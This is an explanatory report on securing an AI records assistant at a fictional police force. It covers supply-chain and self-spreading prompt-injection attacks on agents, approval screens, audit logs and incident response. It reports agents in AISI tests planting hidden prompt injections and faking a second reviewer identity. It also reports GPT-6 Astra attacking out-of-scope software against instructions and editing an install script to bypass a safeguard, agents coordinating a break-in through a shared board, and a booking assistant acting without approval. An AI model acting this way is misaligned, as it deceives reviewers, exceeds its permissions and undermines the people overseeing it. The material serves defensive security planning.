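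Willison describes one attempt in which an agent submitted harmful code containing a hidden prompt injection to a project. The agent then used a second identity to claim to have reviewed the code. The hidden text was presumably included in case the project used an AI agent as a reviewer. Willison finds the behaviour unsurprising in agents that had internet access and no cyber safeguards.

AISI followed this up in September with a simulation that involved no live systems. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. However, GPT-6 Astra may have detected that the setting was simulated (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)).

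In all of these cases, the testers had set the models a hacking task, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a police supplier's coding agent would sabotage its own work. A more ordinary worry is that the agent will write insecure code by accident, as DeepSeek-R1 did more often when the prompt mentioned Tibet. There is less evidence about agents approving harmful code than about agents writing it.

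### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Hostile text can also spread from one agent to another without any code.

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi were the first to demonstrate a prompt that spreads itself, in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). They named it Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988, and aimed it at assistants that draft email replies. The attacker sends an email whose text tells the model to do something harmful and to repeat the text in its reply. The assistant stores the email and later retrieves it when drafting an answer to someone else. The answer then contains private data and a copy of the text, and the recipient's assistant stores that answer in turn. The researchers tested this on email assistants they had built themselves, using models that are now old.

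Later in 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari reported in *Prompt Infection* that self-copying text could also spread through teams of agents, even when the agents didn't share all their messages. The 2026 experiments mostly use text that doesn't copy itself. OMNI-LEAK and the tests of CaMeL on teams of agents showed that an instruction can pass from one agent to the next. For a worm to spread, each agent would also have to copy the instruction somewhere other agents would read it.

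No outbreak of a self-copying prompt outside research seems to have been publicly confirmed. Shai-Hulud is not an example, because it spreads as ordinary code and doesn't need a model to follow its instructions. The prompt injections that agents planted during AISI's test reached real projects, but nothing suggests that the injections copied themselves.

In the nearest thing to a real case, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had built their own message board, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This shows that agents meant to be separate may act on what other agents leave in a shared place, although no outsider planted these messages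 and the agents already had a reason to cooperate because they were working on similar tasks.

At the fictional police force, malicious text could spread through the records system that the assistants share. Suppose a hostile tip makes one assistant copy a paragraph into a draft report, and the officer files the draft without noticing the paragraph. The next detective's assistant then receives it as part of a colleague's report.

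### When an outbreak grows or dies out

Whether a self-copying prompt spreads depends on how many other agents read a compromised agent's output and what share of them obey the prompt. If 20 agents read the output and 10% obey, each compromised agent compromises 20 × 0.1 = 2 more. One compromised agent leads to two more, then four, then eight, and after nine rounds the total passes 1,000.

If the force cuts the reach from 20 agents to 5, each infection causes only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 further infections. An outbreak that began with 100 compromised agents would then add 50, then 25, and die out at a total of about 200. The outbreak shrinks whenever this product is below 1, so the force doesn't need a perfect defence to stop the spread. Agents already compromised can still do damage in the meantime.

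This calculation assumes that:

- every compromised agent reaches the same number of others, none of them already compromised
- every agent that reads the text has the same chance of obeying, independently of the rest
- the text survives each copying intact
- each agent passes the text on once, and nobody intervenes

The results are also averages. With a reach of 20, there is still a 12% chance that the first agent infects nobody.

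Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic, since models often paraphrase, which may break the hostile text, and somebody may notice it. Others are too optimistic, and I would worry most about text that stays in a record. If an agent reads the same report ten times and has a 10% chance of obeying each time, it has a 65% chance of obeying at least once. With a reach of 5, each infection then causes about 3.3 more, so the outbreak grows after all. That figure probably overstates the danger, because repeated attempts tend to succeed less often than independent ones would, but the risk is still a reason for the force to remove hostile text from the records as well as limit who reads it.

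The best current models follow the instructions in far fewer than 10% of hostile texts. At 0.2%, about the lowest published rate for a single attempt, an agent's output would have to reach more than 500 other agents for an outbreak to grow. Few case files have that many readers, but one infected issue of a daily bulletin that all 2,000 officers' assistants read would infect about four of them. So the force should start with its most widely read documents, which the assistant shouldn't be able to write to. Text that an agent wrote also shouldn't enter a shared search index or memory until an officer has checked it. These restrictions mean that a detective may miss a connection that another unit's assistant has already found.

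Much the same arithmetic applies to Shai-Hulud, whose reach is the number of packages that each stolen login can publish. CISA told developers to replace all their credentials immediately, partly so that the worm could no longer publish packages with the logins it had already stolen.

### Checking software before installing it

An approved package list is the simplest control. The force or its supplier lists the packages and connectors it has checked, and its machines install nothing else. This would have blocked the Mythos 5 package, which nobody had any reason to approve. Each entry needs the publisher and source as well as the name, since postmark-mcp had the same name as the genuine project. But a list doesn't help when criminals take over a package that is already on it, and keyv is popular enough to be on many lists.

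Fixing package versions covers part of that gap. The developers record the exact version of every package, including those that other packages bring in, and the software stays on those versions until somebody decides to change them. A force that had fixed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would never have received the extra line. After the first Shai-Hulud wave, CISA advised developers to stay on versions released before 16 September 2025.

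When the force does update, it can wait until a new version is a week old before installing it. PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package after an hour, Elastic's monitor caught ChainDrop on its first day, and the second Shai-Hulud wave went unnoticed for three days, so a one-week wait would have avoided all three. Waiting relies on other people finding the problem, but much of that work is automatic, so it should continue even if many buyers wait.

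Automatic scanners also miss known malware. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four npm releases in September got past npm's malware scanning even though they carried a version of the worm that researchers had already documented. A lookalike connector that stays up for months could outlast any reasonable waiting period.

A signed build includes a record, signed by the build service, of the source code and process that produced the package. That record will be missing if a thief uses a developer's stolen npm password to upload a file from his own computer. The ChainDrop attackers got around this check by putting their files into the project's real source code and letting the usual service build the release, so the poisoned versions had valid signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. The signatures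 correctly recorded where the packages came from, but they couldn't show that an impostor had changed the source code.

### Between an agent's code and the live system

If the supplier or the force uses a coding agent to maintain the assistant, that agent should have no direct access to the live system that officers use. It can propose a change and try it on a test copy with invented records, but a separate service should install the change, using a login that the agent doesn't have.

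The agent must also be unable to edit the rules for installing changes. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, about one in every 1,600. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags in the same simulation. In one of Astra's flagged cases, it modified the software installation script to get around a safeguard on the live system.

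Someone other than the author should review each change before installation. The reviewer's identity matters, as the sham reviewer in AISI's test shows, because two accounts that agree may belong to one person or agent. Practitioners in SecurityBrief UK recommend stricter identity checks on contributors and treating all AI-written code as untrusted until someone has verified it in isolation. A second AI agent can help find mistakes, but text hidden in the code may fool it, and it may miss the same errors if it runs on the same model as the one that wrote the code, so a person should make the final decision.

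Reviewers do better when they compare a new version with the old one than when they read the whole program. A single line of code, number 231, carried out the theft in postmark-mcp. It is easy to overlook in a long file but obvious in a list of changes. ChainDrop's main file was 711 kilobytes of deliberately scrambled code that no reviewer could follow, which is reason enough to reject it. Few police forces employ someone who can do this work, so most have to require it in the supplier's contract.

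Staged release limits the damage from a bad update that gets through. The fictional force could give each update to 20 of its 2,000 officers for a day, which would cover about 100 of the assistant's 10,000 daily actions. If the update makes one action in 50 fail, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 20 officers will encounter the fault. If it makes one in 1,000 fail, the chance is below 10%. If it only copies data to a thief, the officers will see nothing unusual, however many of them try it. Staged release is much better at catching broken updates than malicious ones, but it limits a malicious update to 1% of the officers during that day.

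### The pressure to patch quickly

All these checks delay patches, the updates that fix security flaws. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was and use it against systems that haven't been updated. In *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's NCSC wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. A police force that waits a week before every update can't follow that advice.

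AI tools have worsened the conflict between patching quickly and testing patches first, because they find flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times (2026). A security executive told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that this practice causes failures.

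That month, outages hit air travel, banking and communications in the United States. Officials told Congress that they had no evidence of an attack and pointed to the growing rate of patching, as Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. Some lawmakers went further and blamed patches for flaws that AI had found. The explanations for individual outages, which Mother Jones collected, support this much less clearly:

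| Organisation | Explanation so far | Link to hurried patching |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | It was patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance | The director of national intelligence has stated it publicly |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Routers in Texas and Arkansas flooded its systems with data | Unconfirmed, as it hasn't announced the underlying cause |
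| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware | Unconfirmed, and the bank calls the bug unrelated to cyber security |
| Microsoft | A problem during an earlier increase in network capacity | Microsoft denies any connection with cyber security or AI |

Only one of the four outages has been publicly linked to patching an AI-discovered flaw. Reports also conflict about what officials believe. Starks reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress the outages were unrelated, while Mother Jones counts him among those who suspect a common cause. It is plausible that hurried patching caused the outages, but the series as a whole does not prove it.

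A police force can reduce the conflict by sorting its updates by urgency. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, or 1.4%. The true share is surely higher, because some attacks go unnoticed, but most updates can probably wait a week. The urgent ones fix flaws that attackers are already using, or flaws in software that strangers can reach, such as the program that opens attachments from the tip line.

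Urgent patches should still go through shorter checks. An attacker can label a malicious update a security fix, so the force should confirm the publisher and the signature even when it skips the waiting period. It can also install the patch on a few machines an hour before the others, which would catch an update that stops the assistant from starting.

The force can switch off the assistant itself while someone tests the patch, an option that an airport or a bank often lacks. Officers would search the records by hand for a day. That works only if officers still remember how to use the ordinary search and it doesn't depend on the assistant's connector.

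## Approving actions and reviewing the logs

Some harmful actions pass every automatic check because they look like ordinary work. A detective's login may be allowed to look up the address that an attacker requests in a tip, and a well-isolated assistant can still draft a false report. People can refuse an action before it happens or find it afterwards in the audit log, a protected record of who or what took each action, when, and for what stated reason.

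### Which actions need a person's approval

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of five countries, advises organisations to sort an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre has a similar list that adds external emails, changes to permissions, running code and financial transactions.

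It is easy to underestimate how much it matters whether an agent's actions can be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list, which its user hadn't approved, and it couldn't reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising people to have someone review and approve an agent's actions. Police staff can restore a wrongly cancelled warrant in seconds, but they may not find the fugitive whom an officer let go in the meantime.

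For the fictional force, the list might look like this:

| Action | Who approves it beforehand |
|---|---|
| Search within the open case | Nobody, but the log records it |
| Search outside the open case | The officer who made the request |
| File a draft report | The officer who made the request |
| Add, change or cancel a warrant or a warning about a person | Someone other than the officer who made the request |
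| Send records outside the force | Someone other than the officer who made the request |
| Change permissions or delete log entries | Two administrators, and never at an agent's request |

The actions in the fourth and fifth rows need a second person's approval because the officer may be the attacker or may be using the assistant to help a friend.

### What the approver must see

Suppose a hostile email leads an assistant with write access to try to cancel a warrant. If the approver's screen reads "Update the warrant record as requested?", the only sensible answer is a guess. The approver needs three things:

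- the exact change: the status of this man's warrant goes from "active" to "cancelled"
- its source: an email that reached the public mailbox at 9:12 this morning, from an unverified address
- its effect: officers who stop him will no longer learn that a court wants him arrested

Most people would refuse after reading the second line.

Ordinary software has to build the approval screen, because a hijacked model that writes its own description can present the cancellation as a spelling correction. The software can take the change from the tool call and the source from labels like CaMeL's, and someone can write a description of each type of action's effect in advance. The gateway should then run exactly the approved change, only once, and ask for approval again if anything in it differs.

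The screen still can't show whether a claim is true. For a warrant, that takes a call to the court.

### The cost in staff time

Approving all 10,000 of the force's daily actions at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours of staff time a day. The force could probably find the time if every officer approved their own, which would take only two and a half minutes each. But almost every request would be for a harmless search, so officers would soon stop reading the requests.

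If approval covers only the 2% of actions that change records, the daily load falls to 200 requests, which take 1 hour 40 minutes to review at 30 seconds each. In this force, most of those would be drafts that officers file. Thirty seconds is long enough to read a change but too short to check it. At five minutes each, including some phone calls, the 200 requests would take nearly 17 hours, or about a full working day for two people, which a force of 2,000 could spare.

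### The argument that oversight is not enough

In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, an American AI policy research institute, published a brief arguing that human oversight can't make agents safe for sensitive work. They showed that an agent asked to check outside software for security flaws could end up running a malicious program hidden in it. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with four models.

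Khlaaf and Milanov argue that the models will never reliably separate data from instructions, so some attacks will always reach the approval stage. Requiring approval for every action means keeping an operator present the whole time, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. They add that the operator won't stay alert, citing research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests, and on the loss of attention over repeated dealings with machines. Many operators also lack the expertise to recognise an attack.

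They conclude that an agent should not read untrusted data if the agent can reach security-critical systems or its output informs safety-critical decisions. The fictional police assistant breaks this rule even without write access, because it reads public tips and its answers influence arrests.

The experiment provides little evidence about human approvers, though, because AI Now Institute ran both agents in modes where a second AI model approves most commands, so no person had the chance to refuse. In some runs, the agent detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. A person who received that warning might have stopped. The research cited on people consists of a 2011 review of automation bias, a 2022 article on technology and thinking, and a 2025 study of people writing essays with ChatGPT, none of which measured people approving an agent's actions.

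### How often people approve without looking

Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which was arguing for fewer approvals. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

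Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check that Anthropic sells as part of the product blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The people caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

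Police approvers would probably do better than the testers, who were working on someone else's code with nothing at stake. A line of code is also harder to read than "cancel this warrant". But even if police approvers did three times as well, they would still let through more than half of the dangerous requests. An approver who spent 30 seconds on each request would finish the fiftieth in 25 minutes. The force should therefore divide its 200 daily requests among many people, perhaps 20 supervisors with ten each.

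A more hopeful figure from Anthropic is that users reject the agent's plan for a whole task 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but the rate suggests that people do read requests that are rare and that they can understand. It would be better to show a supervisor one prompt for a complete change to a warrant than six prompts for its separate fields.

The force can also test its supervisors by occasionally planting a fake dangerous request, which the gateway discards even if a supervisor approves it. If supervisors refuse only 3 out of 20 of these requests, the approval step is mostly a formality.

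### What the official guidance keeps

The joint guidance still recommends requiring approval for high-impact actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate repeated this advice in July 2026. The agencies give no figures on how well approval works, and they acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

They are closer to AI Now than this suggests. The full text contains both the strict and the lenient wording found in its summaries. Its introduction restricts agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and its conclusion recommends adding access gradually. The restriction in the introduction makes no exception for agents whose actions a person approves.

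The real disagreement is over whether approval adds enough safety to matter. The evidence supports requiring it for a short list of serious actions, where refusing one bad request in three would still be worth two salaries, but not letting an agent edit warrants on the assumption that a supervisor will catch its mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its own study found the automated check far better at catching dangerous actions.

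An automated check before human approval is sensible, but how well it works depends on the attack. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with the check running. AI Now's attack got past the same kind of check in the same month.

### NCIC hit confirmation

American police already use an approval step that long predates AI agents. They confirm an NCIC match, or hit, with the agency that entered the record. According to the July 2026 edition of the NCIC operating manual, posted online by Utah's criminal justice information system (UCJIS, 2026), a hit alone does not justify an arrest. The two agencies check whether the person is the one in the record, whether the warrant is still outstanding, and whether the agency that wants the person will collect them.

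The holding agency has ten minutes to respond if the request is urgent, for example when the hit is the only reason for detaining someone. It has an hour if the request is routine, such as when the person is already in custody on local charges. To meet these limits, every agency that enters records must have somebody available around the clock. But an agency can also meet the limit by replying with how long it needs to give an answer, so a driver may wait at the roadside much longer than ten minutes.

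If no reply comes, the officer's agency sends a second request and copies in the systems officers responsible for both agencies. The systems officer for the agency holding the record must then take action, including cancelling the record. A third request goes to the FBI. An attacker who disables a police force's systems could therefore cause records of genuine warrants to be cancelled, unless the force can answer these requests from a backup or paper records.

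Hit confirmation can fail in several ways:

- Officers act too soon. In *Herring v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009, a clerk found within about 15 minutes that a neighbouring county had withdrawn a warrant months earlier. Deputies had already arrested the man.
- The false entry is a warning. The files on violent people, gangs, suspected terrorists, sex offenders and people on supervised release don't require confirmation, because their purpose is to warn officers quickly. Nobody has to check a false entry there before an officer acts on it.
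- The attacker has deleted a warrant. Without a hit, there is nothing to confirm.
- The attacker has changed the local file too. The manual allows electronic source documents, so the clerk may confirm a false warrant in good faith.

Periodic validation may catch some of the false records that confirmation misses. NCIC sends most records back to the agency that entered them when they are 60 to 90 days old and about once a year after that, and it removes any that the agency doesn't validate. A false warrant could therefore last about three months before anyone has to review it. Agencies with electronic warrant systems may use software to compare those systems with NCIC. The comparison finds a warrant that is in only one database, but not one that an attacker added to both.

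Hit confirmation would be weaker if a force used an AI agent to answer the requests, because the agent would look up the same local file that a hijacked agent might have changed. The person who answers should be able to check the court's own copy.

### What the audit log should record

Since approvers will miss some attacks and most searches won't need approval at all, the force also depends on its log. For the hostile tip that asked for a woman's address, a useful log entry would contain:

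| Field | Example | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The detective, who logged in with a password and a physical key | Whether the detective was on duty |
| Agent | Records assistant, with a session number | Whether the person or the agent ran the search |
| Model version | The supplier's exact version number | Whether the behaviour began after an update |
| Request | "Summarise the burglary case" | What the detective really asked for |
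| Query | Address search for a named woman | Whether the search fits the request |
| Records returned | Record and version numbers | Whose information the agent received |
| Action | Draft saved, with the approver's name if there was one | What changed and who allowed it |
| Reason | Burglary inquiry, with the case number | Whether the case justifies the search |

Unlike a log of logins alone, the full entry shows that the detective asked for something else.

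The officer should enter the reason for a search before it runs. The model can add its own explanation, but in a separate field, because a hijacked model can write a convincing false one. The log entry should list record and version numbers instead of the records' contents, or the log becomes a second copy of the database that thieves could steal. The version numbers let an investigator recover what the agent read, even if someone has since edited the record.

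The agencies warn that complete agent logs can grow very large. For this force, storage isn't much of a problem. At 20 kilobytes per action, 10,000 actions a day come to 200 megabytes, or 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Reading the log takes more work. If the force uses a language model to help, the model will be reading requests and tips that may contain hostile text, so it should have no tools.

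### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The gateway and the database should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical case in which an insider asks an agent that updates software to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it.

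Administrators can tamper with logs too. One defence is to give each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. Altering or removing an old entry then makes every later code wrong. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so each day the force should send the latest code to an outside body, such as the state agency that audits the force. The assistant should stop running if the log stops working.

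When an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the log entries look legitimate even if nobody has altered them, and the agencies warn that this delays detection. Keeping two logs on separate systems helps, one of the requests that officers make and one of the queries that the database receives. A query with no matching request suggests that someone has stolen the connector's credentials.

### The Louisville searches

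A Kentucky case that involved no AI agent shows how useful a log can be when somebody reads it. Louisville's police run nearly 200 Flock Safety cameras that photograph passing cars' number plates. Louisville Public Media's *A DEA agent used Louisville’s Flock camera database for immigration searches* (2025) reports that a detective shared his password with an agent of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) because they were working on drug cases together. The agent used it for immigration searches in February and March 2025, although a city ordinance strictly limits how far the local police may help with such searches.

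The log attributed the searches to the detective, but it also had a field for the reason, which the agent had filled in truthfully. The reason listed was "Immigration" for 27 of the account's searches and "ERO", the initials of the federal unit that carries out deportations, for 123.

Reporters at the Kentucky Center for Investigative Reporting found these entries in public records and published them in November, about eight months after the searches. The police chief opened an investigation only after they were published. The department disciplined the detective and a lieutenant and demoted an assistant chief. The DEA said its agent hadn't known about the city's rules, and the detective's lawyer said his client hadn't knowingly allowed immigration searches.

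An alert for unusual volume might well have missed these 150 searches, because over two months they averaged fewer than three a day. A weekly search of the reason field for the word "immigration" would have found them at once, but no one in the department was looking at the logs.

Louisville police now require a second proof of identity at login, which makes a shared password much less useful. They also require a crime code for every search and block searches with immigration-related terms. The last two measures may make the log less informative, because someone with an improper purpose will enter an acceptable code. Checking a sample of the codes against real cases would help.

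An AI assistant would make a shared login more dangerous. Under delegated access, anyone with a detective's password can get everything the assistant can find for that detective by asking in plain English.

### How many alerts are real

Software can search the log for suspicious actions, but attacks are so rare that most alerts will be false. Suppose that 5 of the day's 10,000 actions are malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise 4.5 real alerts on average and about 100 false ones.

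| Detector | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.95 | 100 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Two of the first kind, and both must agree | 4.05 | 1 | 80% |

Cutting false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real attacks, while catching more attacks barely changes it. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier how often the detector raises false alarms on ordinary police work before asking how many attacks it catches.

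The last row optimistically assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. A strange but legitimate investigation would probably set off both. Still, flagging an action only when it shows two signs, such as falling outside the open case and coming straight after the agent reads a public tip, should produce far fewer false alarms than flagging it for either sign alone.

At ten minutes per alert, 104 alerts take about 17 hours, so the force would need two people who do nothing else. On most days there would probably be no attack, and they would review 100 false alerts. They are likely to tire, just as approvers do. Even a real alert may not help, as when OpenAI's staff let testing continue before the Hugging Face break-in.

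The force should also check a random sample of actions that raised no alert. A sample of fifty actions a day would have only a 2.5% chance of including one of the five malicious ones, but it would be much better at finding common misuse. If 1% of searches are improper, for example because officers look up neighbours, a reviewer has a 92% chance of finding at least one in the sample within five days.

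### Testing the whole system

In a penetration test, the force pays specialists to try to break in and report how they did it. Acceptance tests cover the model and code review covers the software, but an attacker may get through a gap between parts that each passed their own test. The agencies recommend regular penetration tests that target the agent's behavior, and outside reviews of systems with privileged access.

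For the fictional force, the testers should work on a full copy of the system with invented records, and start from several positions:

- As a member of the public, they send tips and attachments and try to get an address out.
- As a traffic officer, they try to read the gang file through the assistant.
- As a thief with a stolen token, they try to copy records without using the assistant at all.
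- As a hijacked agent, they try to change a warrant and then remove the log entry.

The test also covers the staff, so the report should record whether the supervisor refused the change, whether an alert went off, and how long it took someone to cut off access. If the supervisors know the date of the test, these results will be better than they would be on an ordinary day.

The force should run a full test before launch and after any major change, such as a new model, connector or permission. A full test after every small update would cost too much, but software can replay all the earlier attacks overnight. The replay should include attacks that failed the first time, because an update can let them through. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never received.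 The stronger version caught about half of the attacks it used to miss, but missed about 2% of those it used to catch.

Apollo's method of holding back some attacks is worth copying, because a supplier that knows all of them can protect the system against those attacks and no others. For the same reason, the police force should choose the testers, not the supplier.

A clean report shows only that these testers didn't get in during the time they had. The agencies add that some models behave differently when evaluated, so the test system should resemble the live one as closely as possible.

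### EU and UK duties

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires police to keep logs when they collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in automated systems. For consultation and disclosure, the log must show the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, who was responsible and who received the data. Some older systems had extra time to comply, but the last possible extension ran out on 6 May 2026, so police in the EU can no longer claim an exemption for an old database they connect to an agent. The directive doesn't mention model versions or prompts, so a log can comply with it and still omit half of the fields above.

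The UK copied these rules into its Data Protection Act 2018, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the duty to record a justification. The government reasoned that someone who misuses a police system is unlikely to give an honest reason. That is plausible, but in Louisville an honest reason exposed the searches. British forces can still record justifications, and a force with an AI agent has good cause to, because a mismatch between the stated justification and the query may be the first sign that the agent has been hijacked.

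The EU's AI Act also requires systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically and resist attacks such as poisoned training data. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, and the people overseeing them must be able to stay aware of automation bias. High-risk police uses include judging the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation. An assistant that only finds and displays records may not count as high-risk, but one that ranks suspects almost certainly does. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that covers policing, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

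The UK has no equivalent law on the security of AI systems. Its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, calls for organisations to log what the system and its users do, test the system before deployment and use independent testers. The code is voluntary, so a British police force that wants these measures from a supplier has to write them into the contract.

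## Responding to a compromise and restoring the records

Suppose a reviewer at the fictional force, which now lets its assistant edit records, reads the log and finds that the assistant looked up a woman's address while summarising a burglary. Somebody may have been steering the assistant, and the force doesn't know for how long. The assistant may also have changed some records.

### The order of the response

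The force should respond in this order:

1. Stop the agent. Staff block the assistant at the gateway and freeze its machines, while officers keep the ordinary search.
2. Revoke its credentials and close its open sessions.
3. Preserve its logs and memory, including its saved notes and the text the model was processing.
4. Find out what it read and changed.
5. Warn everyone who received its output.
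6. Restore service in stages.

Staff should freeze the machines instead of shutting them down, because a shutdown erases working memory. They also have to suspend the automatic deletion of each machine at the end of its task, or the evidence will be deleted too.

The FBI wants organisations to save login records and other evidence before they revoke credentials, but without delaying urgent containment, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese news report on an FBI warning about AI attack tools. The conflict between saving evidence and acting quickly mostly disappears if the gateway and the database already write their logs to a separate system, since revoking a token doesn't erase those logs. A force whose only logs are on the agent's machine has to choose, and if records are still leaving the database, it should revoke the credentials first.

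The warnings need to be specific. The assistant carries out 70,000 actions a week, so telling all 2,000 officers that some summaries may be wrong would be little use. If the log lists the records behind each answer, software can pick out the answers that drew on the hostile tip. At three such requests a day, there would be 21 answers in a week. The force should tell the officers who received them, and any prosecutor who has a report based on one, what is suspect and why. If the assistant saved notes after reading the tip, the force also has to trace the answers that used those notes. If the woman is hiding from someone, the force needs to call her before it warns anyone else.

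### When a thief has copied the credentials

Stopping the model doesn't stop a thief who has copied its token, because he can send requests to the database himself, as the Drift thieves did with Salesforce. An executive at the security company Elastic told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that attackers used stolen credentials an average of only eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the figure.

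The force therefore needs a list, made in advance, of everything that could give the assistant access:

- the assistant's own login and the connector's password
- task tokens, and any longer-lived token that can obtain new ones
- the sessions of officers who were using the assistant
- the broker's master credential, if an intruder could have reached the broker
- any account that someone created after the compromise began

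Staff can easily forget to cancel the longer-lived tokens. If they cancel only a token that lasts 15 minutes, the thief can use the longer-lived one to get another. Finally, staff should try every old credential from a different computer and check the database's log for queries that still use one.

### What each hour of delay costs

If a thief uses one officer's session, the quota limits him to 200 records an hour. He can take at most 200 records if the force cuts him off after one hour, and 200 × 24 × 7 = 33,600 if it takes seven days. The force's other limits give different totals:

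| Time until access ends | One session, 200 records an hour | Whole assistant, 5,000 an hour | No quota, 50 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 | 5,000 | 180,000 |
| 1 day | 4,800 | 120,000 | All 4 million |
| 7 days | 33,600 | 840,000 | All 4 million |

Damage can continue until the agent's access ends, which may be well after the first alert. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) cites Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour. In that hour, a compromised agent can affect 200 records with the quota and 180,000 without it.

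These totals cover reading only. If the same quota applied to edits, 33,600 records could be altered in a week, which would be much harder to put right than the theft of the same number. The force makes about 200 changes a day across all its officers, so it could cap each session at five edits an hour with little inconvenience. That would limit one session to 840 edits a week.

### CISA's alert on AI attack tools

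Attackers have become faster because they use agents too. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) about programs, such as ARTEX and Cairn, that use AI agents to automate stages of a cyber attack. The alert covers attackers' agents, not institutions' own assistants. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal, state and local agencies and in critical infrastructure. A spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

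CISA says these tools use familiar techniques and exploit familiar weaknesses, but work faster and against more targets. Canadian officials have dealt with cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems within three hours of choosing the target. A police force that reads its alerts once a day would usually be too late to prevent that access.

CISA asks institutions to act in three areas:

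- Exposure. They should take systems off the internet where they can, patch the most dangerous flaws first, adopt logins that resist phishing, and limit permissions and network connections. The fictional force has to keep its tip line public, but the assistant's administration page can come off the internet.
- Protected logs. They should send logs to a separate platform that security staff monitor and protect from tampering. Staff should look for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.
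- Response. They should name the people who may carry out containment measures that the institution has already approved and tested. They should also rehearse their plans and practise preserving evidence.

Naming people in advance removes most of the hour that Roth describes. In the fictional force, whoever is on duty in the computer room should be able to switch off the assistant at any time without asking permission. A false alarm would take up some of officers' time, but thousands of records could be lost while staff wait for a senior officer. Taking the whole records database offline is more serious, so the force could reserve that decision for a chief officer who is always reachable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* similarly advises organisations to name an accountable executive, and asks boards to accept more frequent brief outages of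 internet-facing services.

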